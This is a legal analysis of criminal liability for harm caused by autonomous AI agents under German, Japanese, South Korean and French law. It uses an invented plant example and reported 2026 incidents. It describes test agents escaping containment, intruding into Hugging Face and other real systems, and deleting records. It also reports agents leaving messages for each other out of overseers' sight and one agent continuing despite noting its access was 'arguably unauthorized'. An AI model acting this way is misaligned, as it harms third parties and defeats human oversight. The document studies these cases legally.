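# Criminal liability for harm caused by autonomous AI agents in Germany, Japan, South Korea and France

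## What must be proved before these criminal codes can convict anyone?

Under the criminal codes of Germany, Japan, South Korea and France, a court cannot convict an AI system. When an AI system that nobody is steering step by step kills or injures someone, breaks into a computer or causes a loss, prosecutors must find a person, or in some of these countries a company, whose own conduct fits the definition of an offence before anyone can be punished. This is often hard because the harm can come at the end of a long chain of people who each did something fairly ordinary.

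An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal through many steps, using tools, without a human approving each step. *Traditional Criminal Law Categories and AI*, Picotti's questionnaire for the International Association of Penal Law, uses a similar definition from a European Commission expert group, which describes software that receives a complex goal, perceives its surroundings through data and decides on the best actions to reach the goal. The developer is the person or company that builds, trains or supplies the system. The deployer puts the system to work and sets its goal, permissions and supervision. Neither picks the individual steps. If the goal leaves out something that matters, or the agent misjudges its surroundings, a step that serves the goal can also hurt someone. Sachoulidou (2024) points out in *AI Systems and Criminal Liability* that the result may differ a good deal from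 what the designer envisaged or the user expected.

### The plant case

In an invented example, the plant case, a chemical company licenses an agent to run the ventilation and alarms at one of its plants and gives it a target for energy use. To meet the target, the agent shuts off the air to a room that it predicts is empty. A worker is inside and dies, though nobody wanted this to happen. A supervisor is supposed to approve such changes but receives 300 requests per eight-hour shift, which leaves 96 seconds for each if the supervisor does no other work.

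There are five possible defendants. The developer built and supplied an agent that misjudged whether a room was occupied. The company deployed the agent, chose the energy target and gave the agent control of the air. The company's safety manager was responsible for an approval procedure that one person could hardly carry out. The supervisor was the last person who could have stopped the change. The chief executive may never have heard of the room, but made the final decisions on targets and safety budgets. Much will depend on what each of them knew beforehand, for instance whether the agent had misjudged rooms before, but this is still unknown.

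### The elements of an offence

To convict, a court in any of the four countries needs, roughly, a written offence that was in force at the time, human conduct or a culpable omission, a causal link between that conduct and the harm, and personal fault. Lawyers arrange these elements in different ways, but a prosecution fails if any of them is missing. Ikeda (2009), in *刑事過失責任が問われる根拠*, a lecture on how Japanese courts judge human error, starts with a human act or omission and asks whether it matches a statutory definition, whether it was unlawful (self-defence, for example, would make it lawful) and whether the person was culpable.

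The agent's closing of the air supply is not human conduct, so the court has to look at what people did earlier, such as setting the target, or failed to do. Failing to act is criminal only for someone who had a duty to act. Under section 13 of the German *Criminal Code* (1998), the person must have been legally responsible for ensuring that the result did not occur, and the omission must be equivalent to causing it by a positive act. Article 18 of the Korean *Criminal Act* (2023) covers both people who had a duty to prevent a danger and people who created it. For Japan, Ikeda adds that the responsible person must have been able to prevent the result.

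That last condition directly affects the supervisor. Sachoulidou accepts that a person who takes on monitoring an AI system can be liable for not intervening, if the law requires them to intervene. But she doubts that such liability will achieve much where the monitor lacks meaningful control over events, either because long passive watching dulls attention or because there is too little time. Ninety-six seconds, for example, is probably too short to find out whether a room is empty, though it may be enough to click a button.

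The first test of causation is whether the worker would still have died if this person had behaved differently. This test covers too many people, since the firm that installed the fans also contributed to the death in this sense. Many criminal lawyers, especially in Germany, therefore add a second test, called objective attribution. The conduct must have created a danger that the law does not permit, and that danger must have led to the harm. Article 17 of the Korean act contains a similar requirement, since nobody can be punished for a result unconnected with the danger their act created.

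AI systems make both tests harder to apply because so many people and departments design, train, supply, update and monitor them. Sachoulidou calls this the "problem of many hands" and notes that it is familiar from large companies. She argues that AI adds unpredictability, which can obscure or even break the causal link. Under Article 19 of Korea's criminal code, if several independent acts coincide and nobody can establish which of them produced the result, each counts only as an attempt. But Article 25 defines an attempt as an *intended* crime that was not completed. So if several people were merely careless, and the court cannot treat them as having acted jointly, the rule seems to lead to acquittal.

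In the plant case, the first link would probably be easy to prove, since the system's logs should contain the command and the request that preceded it. It would be harder to establish whether a slower flow of requests, or a rule that a person must look into the room first, would have saved the worker. Where the accusation is an omission, causation depends entirely on that answer.

### Why judges may not fill the gaps

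If no criminal provision covers the release of a badly tested agent, a judge must acquit, even if the judge thinks the release was as bad as anything in the code. Section 1 of the German Criminal Code allows punishment only if the law made the act punishable before it was committed, and Article 1 of the Korean Criminal Act likewise ties criminality to the statute in force at the time. In Japan, the principle rests on Articles 31 and 39 of the constitution. In France, Article 111-4 of the Penal Code requires judges to interpret criminal statutes strictly. The principle exists because people must be able to know in advance what is punishable, and because defining crimes is the legislature's job.

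This principle forbids analogy, which means applying a provision to a case outside its words because the case resembles those the words cover. Judges may still interpret the words, and the line between interpretation and analogy is open to dispute. In 1899 Germany's Imperial Court refused to treat the tapping of electric current as theft, because theft required a "thing" and current was not one. Parliament passed a special statute the following year. In 1903 Japan's highest court held that electricity could be stolen, because a person can control it. Courts applying very similar principles can thus reach opposite results about new technology. But they must base their decisions on what the words of the offence mean, however serious the harm.

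Punishment expresses blame, and these legal systems largely reserve blame for people who could have acted otherwise. Strict criminal liability would let a court convict a deployer simply because its agent killed someone, without any proof of fault. That would remove much of the difficulty, but it conflicts with this principle. Civil law can impose liability without fault because its purpose is to compensate the victim, and Hörnle, in *The Challenges of Human–Robot Interaction for Substantive Criminal Law*, accepts that compensation through tort law and compulsory insurance could be more pressing than punishment. Sachoulidou argues that a court that simplified causation in order to have somebody to punish would be using the human as "a mere object of liability", and she thinks it better to admit that in some cases nobody is responsible. A serious objection is that this rewards whoever deploys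 the least predictable system, but that is a problem for legislators, since a court cannot solve it by convicting a person without fault.

The rule against strict liability has exceptions. In France it does not cover *contraventions*, the least serious class of offence. Under the last paragraph of Article 121-3, quoted in full in Bossan's *Droit pénal général*, the prosecution need not normally prove intention or negligence for these offences, but *force majeure* (an event beyond the person's control) is a defence. Another exception concerns intentional crimes that carry a heavier penalty if they lead to a graver result, such as an assault that ends in death. Section 18 of the German code requires at least negligence as to that result, and Article 15(2) of the Korean act requires that it was foreseeable, but Japan's Supreme Court has required only causation. Since these offences begin with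 an intentional crime, this difference between the countries hardly affects accidents like the one at the plant.

### Intention unless the statute provides otherwise

In all four countries, a person is guilty only if they acted intentionally, unless the statute expressly punishes negligence. The rule is in section 15 of Germany's Criminal Code, Article 38 of Japan's Penal Code, Articles 13 and 14 of South Korea's Criminal Act, and Article 121-3 of France's Penal Code.

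Bossan shows French students how to apply Article 121-3 of the Criminal Code. For a *crime*, the gravest class of offence, the prosecution must prove intention. For a *délit*, the middle class, it must also prove intention unless the text defining the offence refers to carelessness. Article 222-9, on violence that causes permanent disability, has no such wording, so it requires intention. Article 221-6, on involuntary homicide, does not require intention because it refers to clumsiness, imprudence, inattention, negligence and breach of a statutory safety duty. Article 121-3 also allows for *délits* of deliberately endangering others, again only where a statute creates them.

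Bossan quotes a classic French formula for intention, in which the person knows the act is illegal and performs it while seeking the prohibited result. German, Japanese and Korean law go further and include conditional intent, which means recognising that harm is possible and accepting it. Ignorance of the facts usually rules out intention. Under German law, a person who is unaware of a fact that forms part of the offence lacks intention but can still be liable for negligence. Article 38(2) of the Japanese code, which CJAD's *Mistake of fact* reproduces, protects a person who did not know the facts that made the crime more serious. If the supervisor at the plant believed the room was empty, a charge of intentional killing fails.

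Defendants seldom admit what they knew, so courts infer it. Bossan gives the example of an antique dealer who bought stolen goods far below the market price. The court of appeal in Nancy convicted him in 2009 because a professional with his experience must have known where they came from. A court could similarly infer that a developer knew of a risk if its own test reports recorded repeated errors about occupied rooms, but that knowledge alone would not show that the developer wanted anyone to die.

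The remaining basis for liability is negligence, which means causing a prohibited result by failing to take care that was owed, where the person could have foreseen and avoided the result. Article 14 of the Korean act refers to a neglect of "normal attention". The French test is normal diligence, judged in light of the person's tasks, skills, authority and means. Sachoulidou argues that negligence cannot apply where an AI system's autonomous learning makes the harm unpredictable for everyone involved. How many cases this argument covers depends on how precisely the defendant must have foreseen the harm. Many people could have predicted that a system guessing which rooms are empty would sometimes guess wrong, even if hardly anyone could have predicted that the agent would cut the air to this room on this day. Picotti raises the same problem when he asks national experts whether a person's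 state of mind must cover the exact way in which the AI system commits the offence.

### Negligent death and injury in the four codes

All four codes expressly punish negligent killing and negligent injury, so the plant case does not fail for lack of a negligence offence. The penalties differ widely.

| Country | Negligent death | Negligent injury | Graver form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | s. 222: up to 5 years or a fine | s. 229: up to 3 years or a fine | No separate offence |
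| Japan | Art. 210: fine up to ¥500,000 | Art. 209: fine up to ¥300,000, or a petty fine | Art. 211, professional or gross negligence causing death or injury: up to 5 years or a fine up to ¥1 million |
| South Korea | Art. 267: up to 2 years or a fine up to ₩7 million | Art. 266: fine up to ₩5 million, detention or a minor fine | Art. 268, occupational or gross negligence causing death or injury: up to 5 years or a fine up to ₩20 million |
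| France | Art. 221-6: up to 3 years and €45,000 | Art. 222-19, if the victim is unfit for work for over three months: up to 2 years and €30,000 | Manifestly deliberate breach of a specific safety duty: up to 5 years and €75,000 for death, 3 years and €45,000 for such injury |

The Japanese figures come from *過失により人を死傷させた罪について*, the Japanese Ministry of Justice's summary of the negligence offences. The summary still lists imprisonment with and without work separately, but Japan replaced both with a single form of imprisonment on 1 June 2025 (Ministry of Justice, *White Paper on Crime 2025*, 2025).

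In Japan, ordinary negligence that kills is punishable by a fine at most, so almost everything depends on whether the negligence was "professional". Satō, in *刑法二一一条一項における業務上過失及び重大な過失の概念*, reports that the courts apply the word to any activity dangerous to life or limb that a person carries on repeatedly by virtue of their position in society. They have extended it to hobbies, and to the first time a person does the activity if they meant to continue. Satō suspects that the courts did this to bring careless drivers under the heavier penalty, and finds the result hard to reconcile with the wording. People who run a chemical plant's ventilation for a living are covered without these extensions.

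The distinction between intention and negligence greatly affects sentencing in Germany, where five years is the maximum for negligent killing and the ordinary minimum for intentional killing under section 212. If the victim survives, prosecution can also depend on the victim's wishes. Germany requires a request from the victim unless prosecutors see a special public interest. Japan requires a complaint for ordinary negligent injury, and South Korea bars prosecution in such cases if the victim expressly objects.

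Other statutes can add negligence offences. Article 8 of the Japanese *Penal Code* (1907) extends the code's general rules, including the default requirement of intention, to offences in other laws unless those laws provide otherwise, and the Korean act has a matching Article 8. Japan's Fire Service Act, for example, expressly punishes professional carelessness that lets hazardous materials escape from a facility and creates a danger of fire. The maximum is two years' imprisonment or a fine of ¥2 million, rising to five years or ¥3 million if someone is hurt or killed. If the agent at the plant had opened a valve and released flammable liquid, prosecutors in Japan could have considered that offence as well, but it does not cover a room left without air.

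Carelessness is a crime only where a statute mentions negligence, however large the loss. Section 202a of the German code, which punishes getting past the access protection of someone else's data with up to three years' imprisonment, does not mention negligence. A deployer whose agent breaks into another company's computer is therefore guilty under that section only if the prosecution proves intent.

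## Is it a crime when an agent breaks into a computer and nobody told it to?

Two American AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, disclosed intrusions of this kind in July 2026. Each company was both developer and deployer, and was testing how well its models could hack. The staff wanted the models to break into practice targets, but the models also broke into real ones.

### The intrusions of 2026

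OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models had got out of a closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. In August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) gave a fuller account. The company had given its agents 898 hacking exercises, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and some agents looked for the answers elsewhere. Within a few days in mid-July, they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one and obtained some private data. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 separate operations, according to a Japanese law firm's newsletter, *AI エージェントは、なぜ実在企業へ侵入したのか* (渡邉, 2026). The agents also used four accounts on four other services.

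What OpenAI's staff knew, and when, is the part of its account that matters for criminal liability. In late May an internal team saw an agent reaching the internet without permission and leaving messages for other agents. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day, closed one known route, rebuilt the service and resumed the tests. OpenAI writes that the leaders of that response did not know about the agents' message board or how significant it was. An alert on 19 July led the company to begin stopping the tests, three days after Hugging Face had made the intrusion public.

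Anthropic then searched its records of 141,006 test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three incidents, the earliest in April, in which Claude models entered the real systems of three organisations. In one incident Claude reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data, and in another, harmful software that it had published ran on 15 outside systems. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected to the internet. Anthropic says that neither it nor its testing partner had noticed the error. The two victims that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions either.

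Anthropic later corrected parts of this account. A wider search of about 481 million records turned up no further cases of similar severity beyond a fourth incident, from January 2026, which the company had found in August. The company also disclosed that Claude had deleted records in one of the first three. It withdrew its earlier claim that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated, and now attributes the behaviour to "biased reasoning" and "recklessness". In court, "recklessness" would describe a defendant's state of mind, but Anthropic is describing a model, and none of the four codes allows a court to transfer a model's state of mind to a person. But Anthropic adds that it had seen milder forms of both problems in its models before, and a prosecutor could use that as evidence of what its staff could have foreseen.

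Meta and Google have made similar disclosures, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026), an Associated Press report. By late September the FBI had announced no criminal investigation. Its director, Kash Patel, told Congress that the bureau should pursue people who create such models intending to commit a crime. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, did not expect a prosecution to succeed. In remarks quoted in Lecourrier.vn's *Quand l'IA commet une cyberattaque toute seule, qui est responsable légalement ?* (2026), a news-agency report, he argued that a company or individual would have to be certain that the offence would happen and launch the AI anyway. German, Japanese and Korean courts require less than this demanding version of recklessness.

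The authorities that did act used civil and regulatory law. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", and that OpenAI withheld information from investigators (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). The complaint also alleges more than 80 escapes from containment (Katz, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*). OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). In September, OpenAI already faced another lawsuit over the attacks, and Anthropic was warning that liability for autonomous AI remained an open question (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*).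 Alabama is investigating possible breaches of consumer protection law, and the European Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to РБК's *Bloomberg узнал о подготовке расследований ЕС против OpenAI и Anthropic*.

### The computer offences

Had the same events taken place in Germany, Japan, South Korea or France, prosecutors would have started with these provisions:

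| Country | Provision | Conduct | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Criminal Code, s. 202a | Getting access to someone else's specially protected data by overcoming the protection | 3 years or a fine |
| Germany | Criminal Code, s. 303a | Deleting, suppressing, disabling or altering someone else's data | 2 years or a fine |
| Germany | Criminal Code, s. 303b | Seriously disrupting data processing that is of substantial importance to someone else | 3 years or a fine, 5 years if it is important to a business or public authority, 10 years in especially serious cases |
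| Japan | Unauthorized Access Act, Arts. 3 and 11 | Using another person's login details, or getting round an access control, over a network | 3 years or ¥1 million |
| South Korea | Network Act, Arts. 48(1) and 71 | Intruding into a network without permission or beyond the permission given | 5 years or ₩50 million |
| France | Penal Code, Art. 323-1 | Fraudulently entering a data-processing system or remaining in it | 3 years and €100,000, or 5 years and €150,000 if this deletes or alters data or impairs the system |

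The laws differ in how well the victim must have protected the system. Germany and Japan require that the intruder got past a barrier. Some of the systems Claude entered had weak access protection or none, and at least where there was none, Germany's section 202a would not apply even to a human intruder. South Korea's Article 48 does not mention a barrier, but the country's Supreme Court has looked for a clear limit on access. In May 2022 it upheld the acquittal of people at a hotel-booking company who had used an automated program to collect a competitor's data, because neither technical measures nor terms of use had clearly barred them. French law does not require a barrier, though without one it is harder to prove that the intruder knew they had no right to be there.

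A further difficulty is that no human entered Hugging Face's servers. Under section 25 of the German Criminal Code, a person who commits an offence "through another" is punishable as the perpetrator. Teichmann (2026), in *„Mittelbare Täterschaft" durch kompromittierte Systeme*, argues that "another" has to be a human, because software cannot be mistaken or coerced in the relevant sense and treating it as a person would be the kind of analogy that the constitution forbids. Writing about botnets, networks of hijacked computers that carry out an attacker's commands, Teichmann concludes that the attacker is an ordinary perpetrator who uses a tool. On this view, the court asks whether the defendant created a danger of the kind that the offence covers, and whether that danger led to the result.

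Treating the agent as a tool works well when someone tells it to steal data from a particular company. That person is guilty even if the agent worked out every step alone. The approach works less well when the agent also picked the victim. Teichmann observes that a bot carries out commands and does not decide anything, but that is harder to say of a system that was told to solve an exercise and ended up in another company's servers. Even if a court accepts that the agent was a tool, that settles only who performed the act, and the court must still consider that person's state of mind.

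### Why carelessness is not enough

None of the provisions in the table mentions negligence, so by default the prosecution must prove intention. Article 2 of the Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, which Germany, Japan and France have ratified, also requires countries to criminalise unauthorised access "when committed intentionally". Countries may go further, and there are proposals for a negligent computer offence, but none of these four criminalises negligent unauthorised access.

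Section 202a requires the defendant to have known that the data were meant for someone else, that they were protected, and that the agent was getting past the protection. A deployer who believes the agent is working inside a closed test environment does not know any of this, even if that belief is foolish. Anthropic's staff seem to have been in this position, if the company's account is right.

In France the word *frauduleusement* in Article 323-1 has the same effect, because it means that the person knew they had no right to enter or stay. In one well-known case, a blogger used an ordinary search engine to find thousands of documents from a public health agency that had misconfigured its site. The Paris court of appeal acquitted him of fraudulent entry but convicted him of fraudulently remaining, since he had later come across a login page, understood that the area was meant to be private,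 and carried on downloading. The Court of Cassation upheld the conviction in May 2015. A deployer who discovers that its agent is inside somebody else's system and lets it stay to finish the job is in a similar position. Once the prosecution has proved fraudulent entry or remaining, it can obtain the higher penalty without showing that anyone meant to damage the data.

The agents' own records do not supply the missing human intention. One OpenAI agent wrote that what it was doing was "arguably unauthorized", and carried on. From a human employee, that would be very strong evidence of intention. But a log entry that no employee has read does not make any employee aware of the intrusion, although failing to read the log may be careless.

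In the 2026 cases, the staff did want the models to hack something, which complicates the question of intent. Japanese and Korean courts often hold that a person who aims at one victim and hits another of the same kind acted intentionally towards the second. Prosecutors probably could not use this doctrine to hold a company that intended one intrusion responsible for a different one. The doctrine carries over only a criminal intention, and someone who sets a model against their own practice target has no such intention, because the target's owner has agreed to the attack. German courts would in most cases not carry the intention over at all.

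渡邉 reaches a similar conclusion for Japan. Even where the AI chose the operation, liability under the Unauthorized Access Act depends on who designed, instructed, ran and kept running the AI, and on their purpose and awareness. In 渡邉's view, courts should be cautious about finding criminal intent, but a company that is not prosecuted may still be liable in civil law, and its directors may have failed in their duty to supervise.

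### Conditional intent

The phrase "continued to run" in that list suggests a way for prosecutors to get round the problem. Conditional intent, which means accepting a harm one recognises as possible, is enough for sections 202a and 303a, the Japanese act and Article 48. (It is not enough for every computer offence, since one form of section 303b requires that the person entered or transmitted data in order to harm someone.) Prosecutors could argue that a company that has seen its agents break out before and runs them again has accepted the next intrusion.

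Conditional intent is hard to separate from conscious carelessness, where the person also sees the danger but trusts that nothing will happen. Germany's Federal Court of Justice finds conditional intent if the defendant recognised the result as possible and not entirely remote, and either approved of it or at least came to terms with it to reach their goal. A person who seriously trusted that the result would not occur was only careless, but a vague hope does not count as trust.

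In the legal sense, a person can approve of a result they do not want. In a 1955 case, two men planned to rob an acquaintance and decided against strangling him with a leather strap because it might kill him. They tried a sandbag instead. When that failed, they used the strap, and he died. They plainly had not wanted him to die, but the court held that a person can approve of an unwelcome result if they would rather accept it than give up their goal.

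The court also requires the defendant to have the intention while they can still act on it. In 2016 two men raced through the centre of Berlin, ignored red lights and killed another driver. The Federal Court of Justice quashed the first murder convictions in 2018, partly because the trial court had dated the intention to the moment when the cars entered the junction, when the drivers could no longer prevent the collision. After a second trial it upheld the conviction of the driver whose car had hit the victim. For an AI agent, the relevant moments are therefore when a person starts it, restarts it, or could stop it but does not, and what they learn afterwards is irrelevant to intention.

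Japanese and Korean courts use similar tests. In 1948 Japan's Supreme Court held that a buyer who thinks goods may be stolen, and buys them anyway, has the intention needed for the offence. South Korea's Supreme Court requires that the defendant was inwardly willing to accept the risk. It infers this from how likely an ordinary person in the same circumstances would have thought the result was, rather than relying on the defendant's own word. It has also applied conditional intent to omissions. After the ferry *Sewol* sank in 2014 and 304 people died, the court upheld the captain's murder conviction because he had left the ship without ordering the passengers to evacuate.

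The most helpful precedent on software is probably the Japanese *Winny* case. Isamu Kaneko released a file-sharing program that many people used to copy films and music illegally. A Kyoto court convicted him of aiding copyright infringement, but the appeal court acquitted him, and the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal in 2011. To be guilty, he would have had to recognise and accept that it was highly likely that more than an exceptional few users would infringe copyright with the program, not just know that some people would misuse it. The court also noted that he had warned users against infringement. The case concerned human users who broke the law, so it does not apply directly to an agent that acts by itself. But it suggests that Japanese judges will require more than a general awareness that a technology can cause harm.

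### Running an agent after warnings

On OpenAI's account of events, conditional intent would be hard to prove against anyone. The team that saw the unauthorised internet access in May knew that an agent had broken a rule, but it may not have expected agents to enter other people's protected systems. The people who restarted the tests in July knew about a security problem inside the company, but they had tried to fix it first, which suggests that they trusted the fix. Such trust is typical of carelessness, conscious or not. German courts also look for intention in the mind of a particular person, so they cannot establish it by combining what one team knew in May with what another decided in July.

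California's allegations are more damaging because they include a claim that the company knew its models were dangerous. But "foreseeable" is a negligence standard, so even if a court accepts all the allegations, a German, Japanese or Korean prosecutor would still need to show that some individual actually foresaw an intrusion and was prepared to accept it.

In some cases they could. Suppose a retailer uses an agent to collect competitors' prices, and the agent twice gets past the login of a competitor's customer database. An engineer reports this in writing. The sales director replies that the figures are very useful and leaves the agent running with the same goal and permissions, and the agent gets in a third time. The director knew what the agent did, had a motive for letting it continue and took no precautions. A court in any of the three countries would be very unlikely to regard this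 as misplaced trust. The engineer, who gave a warning and could not switch the agent off, would not be liable.

Most real cases will lie between the two. The number of earlier incidents matters, as do their similarity to the one that led to the charge and the precautions taken after them. A company that changed the agent's permissions after each incident can more credibly claim that it trusted its precautions than one that only added a sentence to the agent's instructions. An awkward consequence is that a deployer who avoids finding out what its agents do is harder to convict of an intentional offence than one who monitors them closely. Courts can reduce this problem by inferring awareness from deliberate avoidance, but they need some evidence that the person suspected what they would find.

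General knowledge of such incidents is also growing. Calo thinks it should no longer be so hard to prove that a company could have anticipated one, now that they have begun to happen. This makes negligence easier to prove, but it helps much less in proving intention. A company that runs a fleet of lorries knows that some of them will be in accidents, but no court would conclude that it intends them.

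The same reasoning applies to the plant case. If the safety manager knew that the agent had twice marked an occupied room as empty and still left it in control of the ventilation, a German prosecutor could consider intentional killing. But the Federal Court of Justice requires an overall assessment of the evidence before it finds that someone accepted that another person might die. A manager who had nothing to gain from the death and relied on the supervisor's approval would probably be guilty of negligence at most. An email from the manager saying that an occasional casualty cost less than the electricity would change that conclusion, because it would be evidence that the manager had accepted the possibility of a death.

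### Why accepted risk is not intention in France

French criminal law does not treat conditional intent (*dol éventuel*) as intention. Someone who accepts a risk is not seeking the prohibited result and may hope to avoid it, so French courts traditionally treated such people as careless.

The present French Penal Code, in force since 1994, made knowingly taking a risk a separate category of fault. Article 121-3 allows statutes to punish this deliberate endangerment, which is more serious than ordinary carelessness but distinct from intention. Parliament has used it to raise the penalties for involuntary killing and injury, and to make it an offence to expose people to an immediate risk of death or serious injury by deliberately breaking a specific safety duty. Parliament has not extended it to unauthorised access, and judges cannot do so themselves.

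In France, the sales director would be guilty under Article 323-1 if they knew that the agent was entering the database and wanted the figures, but not if they merely thought it might enter again. Courts infer knowledge from the circumstances, so two earlier intrusions and a written report might well persuade them that the director knew. The French rule therefore matters most when the defendant saw a real but moderate risk. A German court may convict that defendant if they came to terms with the risk, while a French court should acquit them.

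### Careless handling of data and markets

Carelessness with information is a crime in a few exceptional cases. The clearest example is Article 226-22 of the French Penal Code, which covers people who have collected personal data in the course of processing them, where disclosure would harm someone's reputation or privacy. Passing such data to a third party who is not entitled to them carries up to five years in prison and a €300,000 fine, or up to three years and €100,000 if the disclosure was due to imprudence or negligence. The victim must file a complaint before anyone can be prosecuted.

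This could easily apply to an AI agent. If a clinic lets an agent handle its correspondence, and the agent sends a patient's diagnosis to the wrong person, prosecutors would not need to show that anyone intended it, only that somebody at the clinic was careless, for instance in giving the agent access to every file without checking what it sent out. The article is less useful against an intruder. OpenAI's agents copied private test material from Hugging Face into a public dataset, but test questions are not personal data, and OpenAI had not collected them in the way the article describes. Article 226-16 also mentions negligence, but it only punishes processing personal data without first completing the formalities the law requires.

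Financial markets have comparable rules, mostly outside criminal law. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation expressly includes orders placed by algorithms in its definition of manipulation. Under Germany's Securities Trading Act, manipulation is a crime only if it is intentional, but gross carelessness is enough for a regulatory fine, which can reach €5 million for an individual. South Korea can impose a surcharge for trading that disrupts the market, even if the trader was not trying to manipulate it. A firm whose trading agent learns to move prices by placing and cancelling orders may therefore have to pay a large penalty even if nobody committed a crime.

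### The Paris investigation of X

A French investigation of the social network X may show how prosecutors use offences that require intent against a company whose AI system produces illegal material. The Paris prosecutor's office opened it in July 2025 on suspicion that X had manipulated its recommendation algorithm. The suspected offences included tampering with a data-processing system and fraudulently extracting data, both as part of an organised group. Prosecutors widened the investigation after Grok, X's chatbot, wrote in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz had been for disinfection. They widened it again in January 2026 after people used Grok to produce sexualised images of real people.

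The suspected offences now also include denial of crimes against humanity, complicity in possessing and distributing sexual images of minors, and violating people's image rights through sexual deepfakes. In February 2026 investigators searched X's offices in Paris, and prosecutors summoned Elon Musk, its owner, and Linda Yaccarino, its former chief executive, to voluntary interviews in April. Prosecutors had charged nobody at the time of the search. X has denied wrongdoing and called the investigation politically motivated.

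In Grok's case, unlike the intrusions, human users asked for many of the images. Those users can be the main offenders, and X or its managers may be accomplices. But French law requires an accomplice to have helped knowingly, so prosecutors would have to establish what people at X knew about Grok's output and what they did once they knew. The statement about Auschwitz is harder to classify because, if no user was trying to obtain it, there may be no main offender for anyone to have helped. Careless denial of crimes against humanity is also not an offence.

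### When developer, server and victim are in different countries

The intrusions also raise the question of which country may prosecute. OpenAI is in California, Hugging Face is a Franco-American company, and an agent's commands can pass through servers in several other countries. All four legal systems start from territorial jurisdiction, but each defines it broadly enough to cover some acts by people who have never entered the country.

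Under section 9 of the German Criminal Code, an offence is committed where the person acted, where they should have acted for an omission, and where a result that forms part of the offence occurred. Japanese courts likewise treat an offence as committed in Japan if part of it took place there. Death is part of the definition of negligent killing, so if the worker in the plant case dies in Germany or Japan, that country's courts can try a developer who did all the work in California.

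Computer offences are less clear, because lawyers can disagree about where someone obtains access to data. The server's location is the most natural answer, but the victim may not know where its data were stored at the time. Article 113-2-1 of France's Penal Code addresses this by treating an offence committed over an electronic network as committed in France if the victim is a person living there or a company with its registered office there. Whether the article applies in Hugging Face's case could therefore depend on which company in the group was the victim. Under Article 5-2, South Korea's Network Act applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. Japan's Unauthorized Access Act applies to offences abroad where a treaty obliges Japan to punish them. The Convention on Cybercrime imposes that obligation mainly for offences by Japanese nationals.

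Even when a country has jurisdiction, it may be unable to bring a foreign defendant to trial. Extradition treaties usually require that the conduct be a crime in both countries, and many American states require more than ordinary carelessness for manslaughter. A German request to extradite a Californian engineer for negligent killing could therefore fail even if the charge was sound in German law. The company is also likely to hold the logs and internal messages needed to show what staff knew, so prosecutors would depend on its cooperation or on help from American authorities. The victim may also not want to pursue a case. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said that companies whose mistakes lead to such attacks should be accountable, but Lecourrier.vn reports that he ruled out suing OpenAI because his company had neither the money nor the time. Such reluctance could also prevent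 a criminal case in Germany, where prosecution under section 202a requires a request from the victim unless prosecutors see a special public interest.

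## When is a developer or deployer guilty of negligence in Germany?

Prosecutors who cannot prove intent can still charge negligent killing under section 222 of the German Criminal Code or negligent injury under section 229. Neither section defines negligence, so the courts have developed a test with several steps, and the prosecution must satisfy every step.

### The steps of the test

The court starts with causation. *Milan Schäfer* (Schiemann, 2025) reviews Schäfer's study of how well German criminal law handles harm caused by neural networks. Schäfer expects causation to pose little difficulty, because the system could not have hurt anyone if nobody had sold it or switched it on. Engineers may be unable to explain how the network reached its decision, but this leaves only the way the system caused the harm unclear.

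Next, the court asks whether the defendant breached a duty of care, judged by what a conscientious and sensible person in the same position and line of work would have done. Statutes and technical standards help to establish this, although Münster (2022), in *Bestrafte Innovation?*, treats breaching them as only an indication of negligence. Binding standards for developing AI were scarce when Fateh-Moghadam (2019) wrote *Innovationsverantwortung im Strafrecht*, but he names typical faults: modelling the problem wrongly, choosing unsuitable training data, and failing to check whether the results are safe. For example, if the developer of the plant's agent trained it only on records from office hours, the agent may never have encountered a cleaner working at night. Fateh-Moghadam regards these as ordinary production faults, because developers can usually recognise the danger beforehand. A deployer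 must consider whether it may give the task to an unsupervised system at all, and must then keep checking the system's work.

The harm must also have been foreseeable. Gless, Silverman and Weigend (2016), in *If Robots Cause Harm, Who Is to Blame?*, give the example of someone who touches a wire without any reason to suspect that it will set off a bomb. That person causes the explosion but is not negligent. German courts require only that the result and the main course of events were foreseeable, not every detail.

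German law treats harm as avoidable only if proper care would have prevented it. In a leading case from 1957, a lorry driver left too little room, about 75 centimetres, when overtaking a cyclist. The cyclist, who was very drunk, swerved under the wheels. The Federal Court of Justice did not hold the driver responsible for the death, because the cyclist might well have done the same even if the driver had left enough room. Some scholars, following Claus Roxin, would convict whenever the carelessness clearly raised the risk, but the courts still give the defendant the benefit of the doubt.

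The causal link between the breach of duty and the harm is probably hardest to prove with neural networks. To show that better training would have saved the victim, the prosecution has to establish what a differently trained system would have done in the same situation. Fateh-Moghadam doubts that computer simulations can settle this while the systems remain so hard to explain. But Schäfer thinks the link exists whenever a developer sells a system that fell short of the safety requirements, because the careful alternative was not to sell it, which would have prevented the death. A prosecutor would therefore do better to argue that the developer should have kept the agent away from the ventilation than that the developer should have used better data.

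Even if a defendant could have avoided the harm, the law may not attribute it to them. Lawyers call this question objective attribution. Gless and colleagues give the example of a careless driver who injures someone. The driver is responsible for the death if the victim dies of the injuries in hospital, but not if somebody sets fire to the hospital and the fire kills the victim. Schäfer adds that users who know a system's risks and take the last step towards their own injury are responsible for it themselves, provided that the developer had met its obligations. The worker in the plant case did not knowingly take such a step.

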